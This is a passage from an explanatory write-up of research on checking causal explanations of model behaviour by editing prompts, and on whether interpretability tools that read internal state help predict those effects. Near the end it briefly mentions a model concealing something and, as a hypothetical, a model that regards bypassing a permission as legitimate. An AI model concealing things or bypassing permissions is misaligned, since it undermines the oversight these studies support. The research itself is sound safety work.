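2. Have another model read the responses and flag unexpected behavior.
3. Have an automated investigator propose causes and test them with 5 to 15 edits to the prompt, measuring how often the behavior occurs after each edit.
4. Have a separate judge decide how well the experiments support the explanation.

In one case, a Gemma model made a mistake in a function that generates random numbers. The proposed cause was misleading parameter names. If that is right, renaming the parameters should prevent the mistake, and CHIVE can check this by running the prompt with the new names.

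These checks need only the model's responses, so they work on long answers and on models with closed weights. But with 30 responses to each prompt, a fall from 50% to 30% could easily be chance, so small effects are hard to detect. A new parameter name also changes the wording as well as the meaning, a problem Yang, Levy and colleagues address with paraphrases. Karvonen and colleagues use only the measured effects of the edits as evidence, not the written explanations, because a model wrote the explanations and many probably leave out something important.

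They then tested whether tools that read a model's internal state help predict these effects. The predictor, Claude Opus 4.8 in the main experiments, received a transcript and a proposed edit and estimated the probability that the edit would change the behavior. Some versions could also use one of three tools up to five times. A sparse autoencoder splits a hidden vector into simpler features, a natural-language autoencoder describes the vector in words, and an activation oracle answers questions about it.

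No version with a tool did better than the one that saw only the transcript. This held for two target models and three families of predictors, even when the researchers tried to get the predictors to use the tools better. The tools sometimes helped. In the random-number case, one tool's output described the model as generating a number between a minimum and a maximum, which pointed to the parameter names. In other cases, the tools missed the relevant information or misled the predictor. Their output usually described the feature of the prompt and the behavior, which were both already visible in the transcript, but almost never indicated whether the feature caused the behavior.

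Probes have the same weakness. The result isn't evidence against interchange interventions, because none of the three tools changed the model's internal state. Karvonen and colleagues recommend checking causal claims by changing the prompt or the internal state, though they note that the proposed cause is often hard to isolate.

The result also doesn't show whether interchange interventions would improve predictions about prompt edits, because no predictor received the results of one. In this test, anyone who could run the model could also try the edit directly. These interventions are more useful when no prompt edit changes only the variable being tested. For instance, changing the carry in 17 + 25 requires changing the digits too.

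Karvonen and colleagues mention further limits of their test. Most of the behaviors were simple, such as coding mistakes, and the tools might do better on more complex behavior. Anthropic also uses these tools to look for what a model may have recognized, for example that it was concealing something, which the test didn't measure directly. But such findings often imply a causal claim. If researchers report that a model regarded bypassing a permission as legitimate, readers will probably infer that it would not have bypassed the permission otherwise, and a tool that only reads the internal state gives little evidence for that inference.

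Karvonen and colleagues also used the measured edits to train two models, with 8 billion and 397 billion parameters, to predict how edits would change their own behavior. Both improved, including on a type of test they had not trained on, which asked whether removing a hint would change their answer. Training them to explain their behavior in their own words gave weaker and more mixed results. A model can therefore learn to predict what an edit will do without being able to reliably explain why.
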